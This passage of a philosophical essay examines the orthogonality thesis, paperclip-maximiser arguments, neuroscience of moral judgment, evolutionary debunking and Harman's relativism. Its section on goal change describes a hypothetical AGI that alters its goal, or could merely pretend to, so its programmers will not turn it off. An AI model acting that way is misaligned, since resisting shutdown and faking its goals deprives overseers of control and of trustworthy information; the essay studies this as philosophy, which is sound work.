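Bostrom also avoids the dispute about whether some preferences are irrational. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational and still be very good at planning. An agent could likewise plan brilliantly but lack whatever ability people use to grasp moral facts. The orthogonality thesis is therefore compatible with moral realism, even the kind on which anyone who fully understood a moral fact would act on it.

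### Possible, easy or likely

People use the orthogonality thesis to support three different claims about agents like the maximiser:

- Such a mind is possible.
- Such a mind is no harder to build than an equally intelligent one with better goals.
- Such a mind is likely to arise.

If the first claim is true, no argument can persuade every possible mind, even if nobody ever builds a maximiser. Justifying a worry about what real machines will do requires something closer to the third claim. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by defending the first claim and then relying on a stronger one.

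In his paper, Bostrom mostly argues that such a mind is possible. He says in a note that his thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent machine a particular goal would be easy in practice. But he thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with values like ours.

*General purpose intelligence*, a later defence of a narrower version of the thesis, goes further. It argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist, and that if humans can build machines as intelligent as themselves, they can give those machines an extremely wide range of goals. It then argues that the same is true of any superintelligence we could build, directly or indirectly. This supports something like the second claim, but being able to build many kinds of mind doesn't make them all equally easy to build, and is little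 evidence of which ones people will build.

### Could moral knowledge change its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that Bostrom's notion of intelligence is too narrow for the way people use it. A machine powerful enough to escape human control would need *general* intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons. A person brought up to care only about paperclips or grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor way to spend a life, so we should expect a superintelligence to be able to do the same.

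Häggström replies that a maximiser could reflect on its goal, but would need some standard for judging it. Suppose it wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it judges both goals by which would lead to more paperclips, and that is usually the one it already has. When the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors suggested that it might notice that ecosystems were worth more, Häggström answered that its goal would then have been, from the start, to make paperclips until something worthier came along, rather than simply to maximise them.

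The example of a person raised to count sand doesn't help Müller and Cannon much. That person would also get bored, lonely and hungry, and might fall in love. People usually revise a goal because it conflicts with other things they care about, and the maximiser doesn't care about anything except paperclips.

Müller and Cannon also suspect, probably rightly, that a machine needs to understand agents, their intentions and their ethical reflections to achieve much in the world. But it can understand people's values without sharing them. A confidence trickster may understand very well how much an old woman loves her grandson, and use that knowledge to empty her bank account.

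Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine that wants only to win at the board game Go. They ask why, if it can work out that killing all humans would improve its chances, it can't also work out that killing them would be bad. Häggström first answers that "bad", for this machine, just means "leading to fewer wins", but Müller and Cannon surely didn't mean that. His second answer is better. Suppose "bad" means that the killing would break the Ten Commandments, or that it would leave the world with less pleasure and more suffering. The machine can agree with either statement and remain unmoved, because it cares only about winning at Go.

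Häggström thinks moral knowledge would stop the machine only if an objective morality existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and discovering it made the agent obey. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The last condition is much stronger than ordinary internalism, which requires only *some* motive to act morally. Häggström doubts the combination but doesn't claim to have refuted it. He admits that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable goal like maximising paperclips is possible, which the Tall Order denies.

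He is right to admit this, because defining a maximiser doesn't show that one could exist. The simple planning machine is better evidence that one could. Suppose engineers improve its memory, predictions and search a little at a time. Anyone who thinks it must eventually abandon paperclips for morality should be able to say which improvement would cause this and how.

Sekatskaya is more hopeful about moral discovery. If moral truths are like mathematical ones, she argues, then humans, aliens and machines could all find the same ones. She thinks there would be "a decent chance" that an AI's moral values would match ours, and that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow the true morality even against its designers' orders. But she says that recognising an obligation doesn't compel anyone to fulfil it, and that free agents can choose to do wrong.

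The maximiser could accept most of this. It would study mathematics because theorems help it make paperclips, and it might study morality to predict what people will do. Sekatskaya's more hopeful prediction is about moral agents. The maximiser isn't one if being a moral agent includes caring about what is right. If it requires only the ability to recognise moral truths, the maximiser may be a moral agent, but we still have no reason to expect it to spare the village.

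### Changing its own goal

A maximiser might still have a paperclip-related reason to change its goal. Miller and colleagues imagine one that reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep its promise once it was safe. So it actually changes its goal, giving equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

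Some invented numbers show why this could make sense. Suppose that a maximiser that keeps its goal has a 60% chance of being turned off and a 40% chance of making 10 million paperclips, so the expected number is 4 million. If it adopts the mixed goal, the programmers will leave it on, and it will make 5 million while spending the rest of its time on their projects. A strict maximiser will choose the mixed goal.

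Miller and colleagues list three conditions that would usually have to hold before an AGI changed its own goal. It has to expect the change to serve its old goal better, it has to care how other agents will treat it, and those agents have to be able to see at least part of its goal. If they couldn't, the AGI would lose less by pretending to have changed.

They say this violates the orthogonality thesis, because an AGI's intelligence would help determine which goal it ended up with. But they mean only a strong version of the thesis, on which almost any intelligence can be combined with almost any goal in *every* environment. They don't dispute the weaker version, which requires only that each pair can be combined in *some* environment. They also accept that a maximiser much more powerful than everyone around it would not need to change.

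The machine in the story eventually becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but by then it cares about people and no longer wants to. Anna could therefore reason with it about people's welfare, which limits what the maximiser shows. But no moral or welfare argument made it care about people, and a different bargain could have made the machine worse.

In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance by both adopting a goal that gives equal weight to each product. They then meet a powerful third machine whose goal is to make thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips, and which threatens war unless they adopt that goal. Both agree, because under their shared goal the extra thumbtacks from cooperation would more than make up for the lost paperclips. The original paperclip maximiser has now willingly rewritten itself twice, and its goal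 now includes ridding the universe of paperclips.

### Which goals would survive?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, accepts that a paperclip maximiser is possible and that no moral argument would persuade every mind, but argues that competition would eliminate such narrow goals. A maximiser would have to keep its idea of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changed completely, go on treating paperclips as an end after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and defend itself against rivals that cared directly about becoming more capable. Those rivals wouldn't have to keep relating everything they learned to paperclips.

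The post uses human history as evidence. Evolution gave our ancestors curiosity and a desire for status, which helped them survive and reproduce, and the same drives have led their descendants to do abstract mathematics and build particle colliders. If intelligence can change goals that much, we shouldn't assume that a much greater intelligence would keep exactly the goals it started with.

Critics reply that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone could design, and that its defenders never claimed that competition favours all goals equally. A maximiser could also become very intelligent without valuing intelligence for its own sake, because studying physics and improving itself would help it make more paperclips. One reader of the post mentioned ants, which do extremely well without much general intelligence. And a maximiser might need to win only once, if it could then prevent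 any rivals from appearing. The post treats this last objection as the strongest, and answers that even an unchallenged ruler would have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for surprises, and that more intelligence would help with all three.

The argument from selection is a reasonable challenge to anyone who thinks that paperclip maximisers are *likely*. I'm less sure that translation would be a large burden, since people learned that chairs are mostly empty space and can still count them. But even if the post is right, that doesn't help Anna, because the agents that would win don't care about morality either. If we replace paperclips with intelligence in the maximiser's choice rule, her argument still changes none of the totals.

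The behaviour of today's language models doesn't test whether a paperclip maximiser is possible. These models learn from human writing, and Sekatskaya describes how they can absorb its moral patterns before their developers train them further on chosen principles. If a model refuses to help someone hurt a dog, that is evidence of what this training does, but not of how a mind without it would behave. A cruel model wouldn't settle the question either, since it could have learned its cruelty from us. Language models are more relevant to which goals are likely to arise. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that it would count against its own view if increasingly capable models kept exactly the goals they were trained on, even as their understanding of the world changed.

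## Moral intuitions in the brain and what follows from them

Anna reacts at once when she sees Victor torment the dog, while a paperclip maximiser could watch without reacting at all. Her brain produces that reaction, and neuroscientists have good evidence that brain processes shape moral judgments, although the best-known studies are small and one famous result turned out to be an artefact. Victor would need a further argument to conclude from this that Anna's sense that cruelty is wrong reveals only a fact about her, and nothing about how he ought to treat the dog.

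### Dilemmas in a scanner

In the trolley dilemmas from the psychopathy studies, most people would flip the switch to divert the trolley but wouldn't push a stranger off the footbridge, although either act kills one person and saves five. Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, proposed that people treat the two cases differently because the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a stronger emotional response.

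They tested nine students in an fMRI scanner, which uses changes in blood oxygen as a rough guide to brain activity, and then ran a similar experiment with nine more. Each student read 60 short problems and judged whether the proposed act was appropriate. Some problems, such as whether to travel by bus or train, had nothing to do with morality. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if the act would seriously injure a particular person or group and would do more than redirect an existing threat. Pushing the stranger and stealing one patient's organs to save five others were both personal. Diverting the trolley and keeping the money from a lost wallet were "impersonal".

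Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the other problems in parts of the brain that earlier studies had linked with emotion, including the medial frontal gyrus and the posterior cingulate. They produced less activity in some areas linked with working memory, though one of those differences disappeared in the second experiment. This fits the hypothesis, but the areas linked with emotion also become active when people remember their own past or think about what someone else is thinking. The students may have been imagining the stranger's point of view, whether or not they were also upset.

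A scan also can't show whether a feeling influences a judgment or merely accompanies it, so Greene and colleagues used reaction times to test this. If people have to overcome an emotional response before they can approve of pushing the stranger, approval should take longer than disapproval. In the second experiment, approval did take longer, but only for personal dilemmas.

McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, re-examined those reaction times and found that a few badly chosen cases had created the effect. In these cases the harm had no good purpose, so nearly everyone rejected it quickly. Suppose a student takes 6 seconds on each of ten hard dilemmas, approving of the act in five and rejecting it in five. She also rejects five outrageous proposals in 3 seconds each. Her approvals average 6 seconds and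 her rejections 4.5, although approving of a hard case took her no longer than rejecting one.

Greene (2009) replied in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*. He accepted that the reanalysis had overturned his reading of the reaction times, but defended the broader "dual-process" theory on other grounds. According to this theory, automatic emotional responses drive most people's refusal to kill one person to save several, while slower, controlled thinking drives utilitarian judgments, which favour whatever produces the most welfare overall. He cited a 2008 experiment in which people judged hard dilemmas while distracted by a second task. The distraction slowed their utilitarian judgments but not their other judgments.

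This evidence is better because it doesn't depend on the badly chosen cases. But when Greene divided the participants by how often they gave utilitarian answers, the more utilitarian half gave those answers faster than other answers when nothing distracted them. He suggested that some additional process must speed these people up, and left it for later research. So the theory that slow reasoning competes with a quick feeling may describe some people much better than others.

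### Injuries and magnetic pulses

Researchers can learn more about what a brain area does by studying people in whom it is damaged. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six adults with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, near the midline. The patients were generally intelligent and knew the usual social rules, but they had lost much of their capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Disturbing pictures, which make most people's palms sweat slightly, had little effect on them. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

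Everyone answered questions about 50 scenarios. The patients responded much like the comparison groups to non-moral problems and impersonal dilemmas. They also rejected the act in all eight easy personal cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the trouble of caring for it. But in each of the 13 hard personal cases, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people, a larger share of the patients than of either comparison group said yes to the act.

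For the hard cases, the odds of a yes were 4.7 times as high among the patients as among the healthy participants. If a healthy person had a 25% chance of agreeing to smother the baby, the odds would be one to three. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a patient a chance of about 61%, which is only about 2.4 times as high. In his reply, Greene describes the patients as making about five times more utilitarian judgments, which seems to confuse odds with the number of judgments.

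Koenigs and colleagues concluded that this region is necessary for normal judgment when concern for the victim conflicts with the general welfare. They had only six patients, though people with such specific injuries are hard to find. A more serious problem is that the researchers asked "Would you…?", as in some of the studies of psychopaths, and a patient could say yes while still thinking the act wrong.

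People with this kind of brain damage still seem to act sometimes on emotion rather than purely on calculation. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split money and the other can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. People with this damage reject unfair offers more often than usual, apparently out of anger. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the damage blunts sympathy and guilt but makes it harder for patients to control frustration when someone provokes them directly.

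Later work supports the main result and adds complications. A review of lesion studies, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, reports that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage usually make normal moral judgments, except in dilemmas where they would have to seriously harm someone themselves. In those cases, they choose the utilitarian option more often and more quickly. It also reports that they tend to judge acts by their outcomes and neglect the person's intentions.

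Damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, has the opposite effect in trolley-type dilemmas. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with this damage approved of sacrificing one person less often than healthy people did, and showed more emotional arousal during the task. Anyone who wanted to use the effects of brain damage to find the right answer to the footbridge dilemma would have to explain why one kind of damage leads to better answers than the other.

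Researchers can use magnetic stimulation to briefly disturb a healthy brain. Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, targeted an area above and behind the right ear that becomes active when people think about what others believe or intend. In one scenario, a man lets his girlfriend cross a bridge he knows is unsafe, and she crosses unharmed. Most people condemn him because of what he was willing to let happen.

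Young and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to eight volunteers before they made judgments of this kind, and to another 12 while they made them. In both experiments, the volunteers judged failed attempts to do harm as more permissible than they did when the pulses targeted a nearby control area. In *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets*, MIT News quotes Rebecca Saxe, who led the research, as saying that stimulation "doesn't completely reverse people's moral judgments, it just biases them."

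Other laboratories have found effects in the same area, but the effects vary. Leloup, Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, noted that stimulation sometimes changes judgments mainly of attempted harm and sometimes mainly of accidental harm. They thought the area might have more than one function and that different methods might reveal different ones. *Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation* combined magnetic pulses with recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Pulses to this area produced a stronger early response at the front of the brain when people saw deliberate harm than when they saw accidental harm. People with stronger responses also judged deliberate harm more harshly. These results support a link between the area and judgments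 of intent, though the study didn't repeat Young and colleagues' test.

These experiments are strong evidence that moral judgment depends on the brain, but even before them, few philosophers on either side of the dispute about moral realism thought otherwise.

### Seventeen objects

Victor can infer from this evidence that morality isn't objective only if he adds a premise such as "if a brain computes something, it isn't an objective matter." But brains also do arithmetic. An injury to the parietal lobe can leave an intelligent adult unable to subtract seven from twelve, but the answer is still five. Damage to certain visual areas can make a person see only in shades of grey without changing how tomatoes reflect light. Victor's premise also undermines the neuroscience he relies on, since researchers use their brains to form beliefs about brains.

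*The Meaning of Right* contains a useful example of a property that a mind could perceive without knowing how. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that automatically labels any group of objects with the remainder left after dividing by five. Since

17 = 3 × 5 + 2

a group of 17 objects simply looks "remainder-2-ish" to it, and so does a group of two. This mind might not know any arithmetic, or even how to count. It might just have five words for five ways that groups can look, as we have words for colours.

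The mind would be mistaken if it decided that remainders were an extra physical ingredient of the objects, like electric charge. But it is right to call the 17 objects remainder-2-ish, and anyone who calls them remainder-3-ish is wrong. Yudkowsky says much the same about a red apple. The apple's surface reflects a mixture of wavelengths, and the eye and brain do a lot of processing to turn that into red, but we can still say correctly that the apple is red and not green.

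The remainder example also applies to magnetic stimulation. Suppose a researcher stimulates this mind's remainder area, and the 17 objects begin to look as if they would leave a remainder of 3. The pulse has changed the judgment, but sorting the objects into fives still leaves two over. So the fact that stimulation can change a mind's judgments about a subject doesn't show that the subject depends on those judgments.

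This defeats Victor's argument, but it doesn't prove him wrong about cruelty. Brains also compute things that aren't there, such as faces in clouds. Remainders are unusually easy to defend because everyone can agree on what the calculation is. A second mind might automatically divide by seven, so that 17 objects would seem to it to have a remainder of 3. The two minds could argue about the same pile, with neither making a mistake, until somebody pointed out that they were using different divisors.

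Anna and Victor may be like two people dividing by five, one of whom has miscounted, or like two people dividing by different numbers. Yudkowsky thinks that when a person says "should", the word stands for an enormous calculation that nobody could write down. It includes questions about whether everyone survived, how many people are happy and whether they control their own lives, as well as the arguments that would change the person's mind. On this account, an act can really be right, much as a pile can have a remainder of two when divided by five. Many realists want more than this, because they think wrongness is something Anna uses her calculation to detect and could get completely wrong. They therefore can't simply identify wrongness with whatever her calculation would eventually produce.

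### What a debunking argument adds

A better argument against Anna would be based on where her belief came from. Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), asks us to imagine a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo. If you discovered that you believed this only because someone had slipped you the pill, you ought to stop being confident about it until you had checked.

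The pill is relevant because it would have given you the belief whoever had won. A debunking argument uses this feature of a belief's history:

1. Certain causes explain why a person holds a belief.
2. Those causes don't track whether the belief is true.
3. So, unless the person has some other support for the belief, it is unjustified.

The brain studies help with step 1, but they don't establish step 2. A physical account of how Anna sees a tomato includes the tomato, so it doesn't debunk her belief that the tomato is there. An account of how she came to believe that cruelty is wrong debunks that belief only if nothing in it, including her upbringing and her species' history, has anything to do with whether cruelty is wrong.

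Even a successful debunking argument shows only that our moral beliefs are unjustified. If another pill made people believe that Napoleon *lost* at Waterloo, they would have no good reason for their belief, although it would be true. Similarly, a debunker could show that nobody knows cruelty is wrong without showing that it isn't wrong. To draw a conclusion about moral truth itself, the debunker needs a further premise, such as that we shouldn't believe in facts we have no way of discovering.

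Step 2 is also hard to test. With the Napoleon pill, we can ask what you would have believed if he had really won, and the answer is the same thing you believe now. It is much less clear how to ask what Anna would have believed if cruelty had been fine, since most realists think it couldn't have been. Sharon Street avoids this difficulty by asking realists to explain how our moral beliefs could have come to match the moral facts.

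### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street set out the argument in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). She starts by claiming that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Almost everyone thinks that parents have more reason to help their own children than to help strangers, and that a favour calls for a favour in return, while hardly anyone thinks that kindness is a reason to attack the person who showed it. Ancestors who neglected their children and attacked those who helped them would have left few descendants.

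She thinks natural selection influenced basic tendencies, such as feeling that a crying child demands attention, rather than producing complete moral opinions. Culture and reflection have shaped those tendencies ever since. But if the tendencies had been different, we would probably have ended up with very different moral opinions. Charles Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

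Street then asks realists how natural selection's influence on our values relates to the moral facts, which on their view don't depend on our attitudes. They can deny or claim that there is a relation, and she thinks both answers create problems for their view.

- **No relation.** Selection then pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the moral facts. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. You might arrive, but it would be an extraordinary piece of luck. Careful reflection doesn't help much, because we can test one value only against others, and selection has influenced those too.
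- **Some relation.** The obvious suggestion is that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise moral facts. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and argues that it loses to a simpler one. Parents who felt they had reason to feed their children fed them, and the children lived. This explains why the feeling spread, whether or not the parents really had such a reason.

The claim that our ancestors recognised moral facts is also a poor explanation of values we now reject. People readily favour members of their own group and distrust outsiders, which is odd if selection gave us an ability to see moral truth. If selection instead favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, it is easy to understand why we have these tendencies as well as the values we still accept.

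Some realists try to answer Street's argument by identifying moral facts with ordinary ones. If wrongness is the same thing as causing needless suffering, our ancestors could certainly notice it and may have benefited from doing so. Street replies that we need a reason to identify wrongness with causing needless suffering rather than with, say, disloyalty to one's clan. We would use our existing moral judgments to settle that question, but she wants an explanation of why those judgments are reliable.

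Street's own solution is to give up realism. If what Anna has reason to do depends on her own values, it is no surprise that they are a fairly good guide to it. On this view, Anna can keep believing that she should help the dog. Street thinks that realism, combined with what we know about evolution, would make that belief look like a lucky guess.

### How realists reply

David Enoch accepts that moral facts don't cause our moral beliefs and that our beliefs don't create moral facts. He looks for a third factor that would explain why the two match, as hot weather explains why ice cream sales and drownings rise together. Enoch proposes that this factor is survival. Natural selection favours creatures whose values help them survive, and survival is, at least in general, somewhat good. Creatures shaped by selection will therefore tend to value things that really are good.

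This explanation doesn't directly cover the dog, whose suffering had little effect on human survival. Enoch answers that the match needs only to be rough at first. People who begin with some roughly correct values can use reasoning to correct and extend them, for example by noticing that a dog's pain is much like a child's.

The obvious complaint is that Enoch assumes a moral fact, that survival is good, to explain how we could know moral facts. Someone who had taken Joyce's pill could similarly reason that the pill makes people believe Napoleon won, that Napoleon did win, and that the pill therefore makes people believe the truth.

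Enoch has a partial answer. The man who took the pill can look in a history book, which doesn't depend on the pill, but nobody can check their most basic beliefs without using some of them. We explain why human eyesight is reliable by describing light, objects and eyes, and we learned about all of these partly by looking. If such circularity always made trust unjustified, our trust in our eyes would be unjustified too. But Enoch admits that it is still somewhat lucky that selection favours something good, and he counts this as a modest weakness of realism.

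Katia Vavova raises a related question in "Debunking Evolutionary Debunking" (2014) about what the debunker may assume. To show that evolution has probably led us to mistaken moral beliefs, we have to know something about what is morally true. If we may assume that pain is bad and that children deserve care, then evolution seems to have led us fairly close to the truth. If we must set aside every moral belief, then for all we know, morality consists of whatever helped our ancestors survive, and we have no more reason to think we are wrong than to think we are right.

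A debunker may answer that we should give up any belief we have no independent reason to trust. Vavova replies that this demand would also rule out trusting our senses, since we have no independent reason to trust them once we set aside everything we have learned by using them. So the argument either relies on some of the moral assumptions it was meant to discredit, or it becomes a general scepticism that isn't specific to Darwin or morality.

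Vavova's reply works well against the claim that evolution has shown our moral beliefs to be baseless, but less well against Street's comparison between theories. Our best explanation of why people believe in cliffs mentions cliffs, so a realist about cliffs has no coincidence to explain. A moral realist, unlike Street's kind of anti-realist, still has to say that selection happened to give us values that fit the moral facts, even though those facts had no influence on it. That is a reason to prefer Street's theory, but other considerations could outweigh it, including the strangeness of saying that a Caligula with perfectly coherent values makes no mistake.

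### Distrusting only some intuitions

Greene uses psychology for a narrower purpose, to discredit some moral intuitions but not others. In 2001, Greene and colleagues called their conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and didn't claim to have shown that any judgment was right or wrong. But in a later essay, "The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul", Greene argued that when people refuse to push the stranger, they are responding to an emotional alarm, which probably evolved because our ancestors needed to avoid violence at close quarters. He thought philosophers then invent principles about rights and respect to justify that feeling. If so, he concluded, we should trust those principles less and give more weight to saving as many people as possible.

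Some of the best evidence for this came from questionnaires rather than brain scans. In a 2009 study, Greene and other colleagues gave people different versions of the footbridge case. Only 31% approved of pushing the man with bare hands and 33% of pushing him with a pole, but 63% approved of using a switch to drop him onto the track through a trapdoor. In each version, the man dies and his body stops the trolley. The versions differ in whether the agent uses the force of his own muscles. Bence Bago and colleagues tested the same idea with about 27,500 people in 45 countries and reported in 2022 that this kind of force affects judgments in Eastern, Southern and Western countries.

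Selim Berker objected to Greene's use of such data in "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009). He considered several ways of reading the argument and thought this was the best of them:

1. The emotional processes behind judgments like "don't push him" respond to how personal the harm is.
2. How personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
3. So those processes respond to something morally irrelevant.
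4. So we should give the judgments they produce no weight, unlike judgments that favour saving more lives.

Science can support step 1, but step 2 is a moral claim, and Berker points out that no experiment could establish it. We reach it by thinking about examples. Once we have decided which features of a case matter, we can criticise any judgment that responds to the wrong ones, regardless of whether an emotional or a calculating part of the brain produced it.

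Berker also doubted that these judgments respond to how personal a harm is. He used a case from Frances Kamm in which five people are on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. Pushing the turntable will swing them clear, but it will also strike and kill a bystander. This creates a new threat to a particular person, so it counts as personal by the 2001 criteria, yet many people think it is permissible. Even if step 3 were true, step 4 wouldn't follow, because a judgment that counts only lives may ignore something that matters, such as whether you are using a person as a tool. Ignoring something that matters would be just as bad as responding to something that doesn't.

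Greene later answered, in "Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality" (2014), that scientific facts can still change our moral conclusions when we combine them with moral assumptions that nobody disputes. For example, if researchers discover that a defendant's race influences whether juries impose the death penalty, that discovery gives us a reason to distrust the verdicts. The objection also depends on the moral premise that race shouldn't influence sentencing, but everyone already accepts that premise.

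This is a fair reply, and it shows that Berker's objection is strongest against the neuroscience. People often don't know what influences their judgments. Few of those who refuse to push the stranger would say they refused because pushing takes physical force, so we learn something from the questionnaire studies that we might not have found by reflection. The scans' contribution is much harder to see. If we learned that a different part of the brain produced the same pattern of answers, we would have the same reason to worry about the pattern.

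The two premises are also easier to doubt here than in the jury example. Almost nobody thinks race should affect a defendant's sentence, but some people think a willingness to kill with your own hands shows something important about how you regard your victim.

Greene's argument doesn't threaten Anna's judgment about the dog, because she would object just as strongly if Victor tormented it with a remote-controlled shock collar. His method also couldn't discredit every moral intuition at once, because he can dismiss the reaction to pushing only by trusting the intuition that it makes no moral difference whether a man is killed by a push or by a switch.

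## Relativist accounts of moral truth and the objectivist reply

Greene discards some moral intuitions and keeps others, so he assumes that the footbridge case has a right answer. A relativist thinks it may have several, each right by a different standard. Victor would like to reach relativism by a short route. Nobody has an argument against cruelty that would persuade everyone, he says, so cruelty is wrong only for people like Anna. Written out in full, his reasoning is:

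1. No argument that cruelty is wrong would persuade every mind.
2. A moral claim is true for everyone only if some argument for it would persuade every mind.
3. So "cruelty is wrong" isn't true for everyone.
4. So cruelty is wrong only relative to some people's standards.

Step 1 is true, since for any argument we can describe a mind that understands it and carries on as before. But step 1 is about minds and step 3 is about cruelty, so Victor needs step 2 to connect them, though he never states it.

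He also needs an argument to get from step 3 to step 4. An error theorist like Mackie accepts step 3 and concludes that cruelty isn't wrong at all, so a relativist still has to show that moral claims can be true in a relative way.

### Who accepts the missing premise

Hardly anyone accepts step 2 as it stands. If it covered every kind of claim, it would make the age of the Earth relative. It would also undermine itself, because no argument for it would persuade every mind. If it covers only moral claims, Victor has to explain why moral claims are different.

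The relativist could answer that moral claims make demands on people, and that a demand does not bind someone who could never come to accept it. This idea is serious, but it supports a weaker premise than the relativist's. Smith held one version, on which there are moral truths only if all *fully rational* agents would end up with the same desires. He expected they would, so he didn't become a relativist.

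Harman's version requires even less, because a demand needs to be acceptable only to the person it applies to. Peped's *Summary*, a teaching page on Harman, sets out his argument like this:

1. A moral demand binds someone only if she could rationally accept it.
2. What people can rationally accept may differ "all the way down".
3. So the demands that bind them may differ all the way down too.

"All the way down" rules out differences that come from circumstances. People ought to drive on the left in England and on the right in France, but both duties follow from one principle, that people should drive on the side local law requires. Harman thinks some differences have no such principle behind them. His first premise doesn't require anyone to actually be persuaded. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Harman, Gilbert (1938–)*, a demand still applies to someone who rejects it only out of ignorance.

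Realists like Enoch and Parfit reject even this weaker premise, because they believe in external reasons, which apply to Victor regardless of what he could come to accept. Yudkowsky also rejects Victor's inference, as do some relativists. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (available from LibreTexts), David Velleman bases his case on the observations that people have lived by incompatible moral norms and that nobody has shown any one set to be universally valid. He says this doesn't rule out a universally valid morality.

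### Harman on Hitler

Harman set out his relativism in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), which later appeared in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman, 2015). He compares "wrong" to "large". A dog can be large for a chihuahua and small for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without specifying a comparison. He thinks an act can likewise be wrong in relation to one agreement and not another. Such an agreement can be tacit, and exists when each member of a group intends to stick to certain principles on the understanding that the others do too.

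He applies this only to what he calls inner judgments, such as "Victor ought not to do that" or "it was wrong of Victor to do that". An inner judgment implies that the person has a reason to act differently, and that the speaker endorses this reason. Harman assumes that such reasons come from the person's own goals, desires and intentions. He writes the moral "ought" as a relation with four places:

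*Ought(A, D, C, M)*

In words, given that agent *A* has motivating attitudes *M*, and given considerations *C*, the best reasons support act *D*. Speakers rarely mention *M*, because they assume that they, the agent and their audience all share it. They can also appeal to attitudes they don't share, as when a man says, "As a Christian, you ought to turn the other cheek", and then says that he is going to hit back.

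Harman thinks it is a mistake to make an inner judgment about an agent who doesn't share the attitudes behind it. He imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting "the family" and despising everyone else, and who has been assigned to kill a bank manager. Our arguments would only make the employee laugh. Harman thinks we can call him a criminal and send the police after him, but he says it would be a misuse of language to say that the employee ought not to kill the manager.

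Harman finds the same oddness in "Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews", which sounds too weak, whereas "Hitler was evil" sounds right. He argues that the size of the crime doesn't explain this. Stalin also killed millions, yet "he still ought not to have done it" sounds natural to an admirer who thinks Stalin acted in anguish to prevent something worse. Harman concludes that "ought" sounds odd when we think moral considerations couldn't have motivated the person.

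A sentence can sound odd and still be true. "Hitler was not a considerate man" sounds odd because it is a ridiculous understatement. "Ought not" often suggests that the speaker is offering advice or joining in someone's deliberation, which would be silly with Hitler. With Stalin, there is at least some imagined deliberation to join. So an objectivist can accept Harman's observation about how the sentences sound and still insist that Hitler ought not to have done what he did.

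Harman also acknowledges that he assumes, rather than proves, that reason alone can't motivate people. If Gewirth's or Korsgaard's argument had succeeded, the killer would have a reason to spare the manager no matter what his family had taught him.

Even if Harman's 1975 thesis is right, it supports less than Victor wants. Harman allows us to say that a killing was wrong, that it ought not to have happened and that the killer is evil. He objects only to saying that it was wrong *of the killer* to do it. He neither asserts nor denies that some moralities are objectively better than others. So Anna can still say that what Victor does to the dog is wrong, and the only claim she may have to give up is that Victor ought to stop.

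Harman's best evidence for an agreement is that it would explain the puzzling fact that most people think harming someone is much worse than failing to help him. Rich and poor alike benefit from a rule against harm, but a strong duty to help would mostly burden the rich, so a bargain between them would include a firm rule against harm and only a weak duty to help. This is a good explanation of why people hold that view, but it doesn't show that they are right, and many would say that the power of the rich in such a bargain is a reason to distrust the result. A dog has no bargaining power, so the agreement would protect it only if enough people happened to care about it.

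In *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity* (1996), a debate with Judith Jarvis Thomson, Harman defended a broader thesis by comparing morality to motion. People before Einstein may have thought that motion was absolute, but their claims about it were true only relative to a frame of reference. Harman argued that moral claims are likewise true only relative to a moral framework, whatever people mean by them. *What Is Harman Style Relativism* argues that this way of assigning truth conditions presupposes a theory of meaning that Harman never supplied. Thomson defended objectivity as the view that we can find out that some moral sentences are true. Harman could agree that we often find this out, relative to a framework, so they disagreed mainly about whether that qualification is needed.

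### The argument from disagreement

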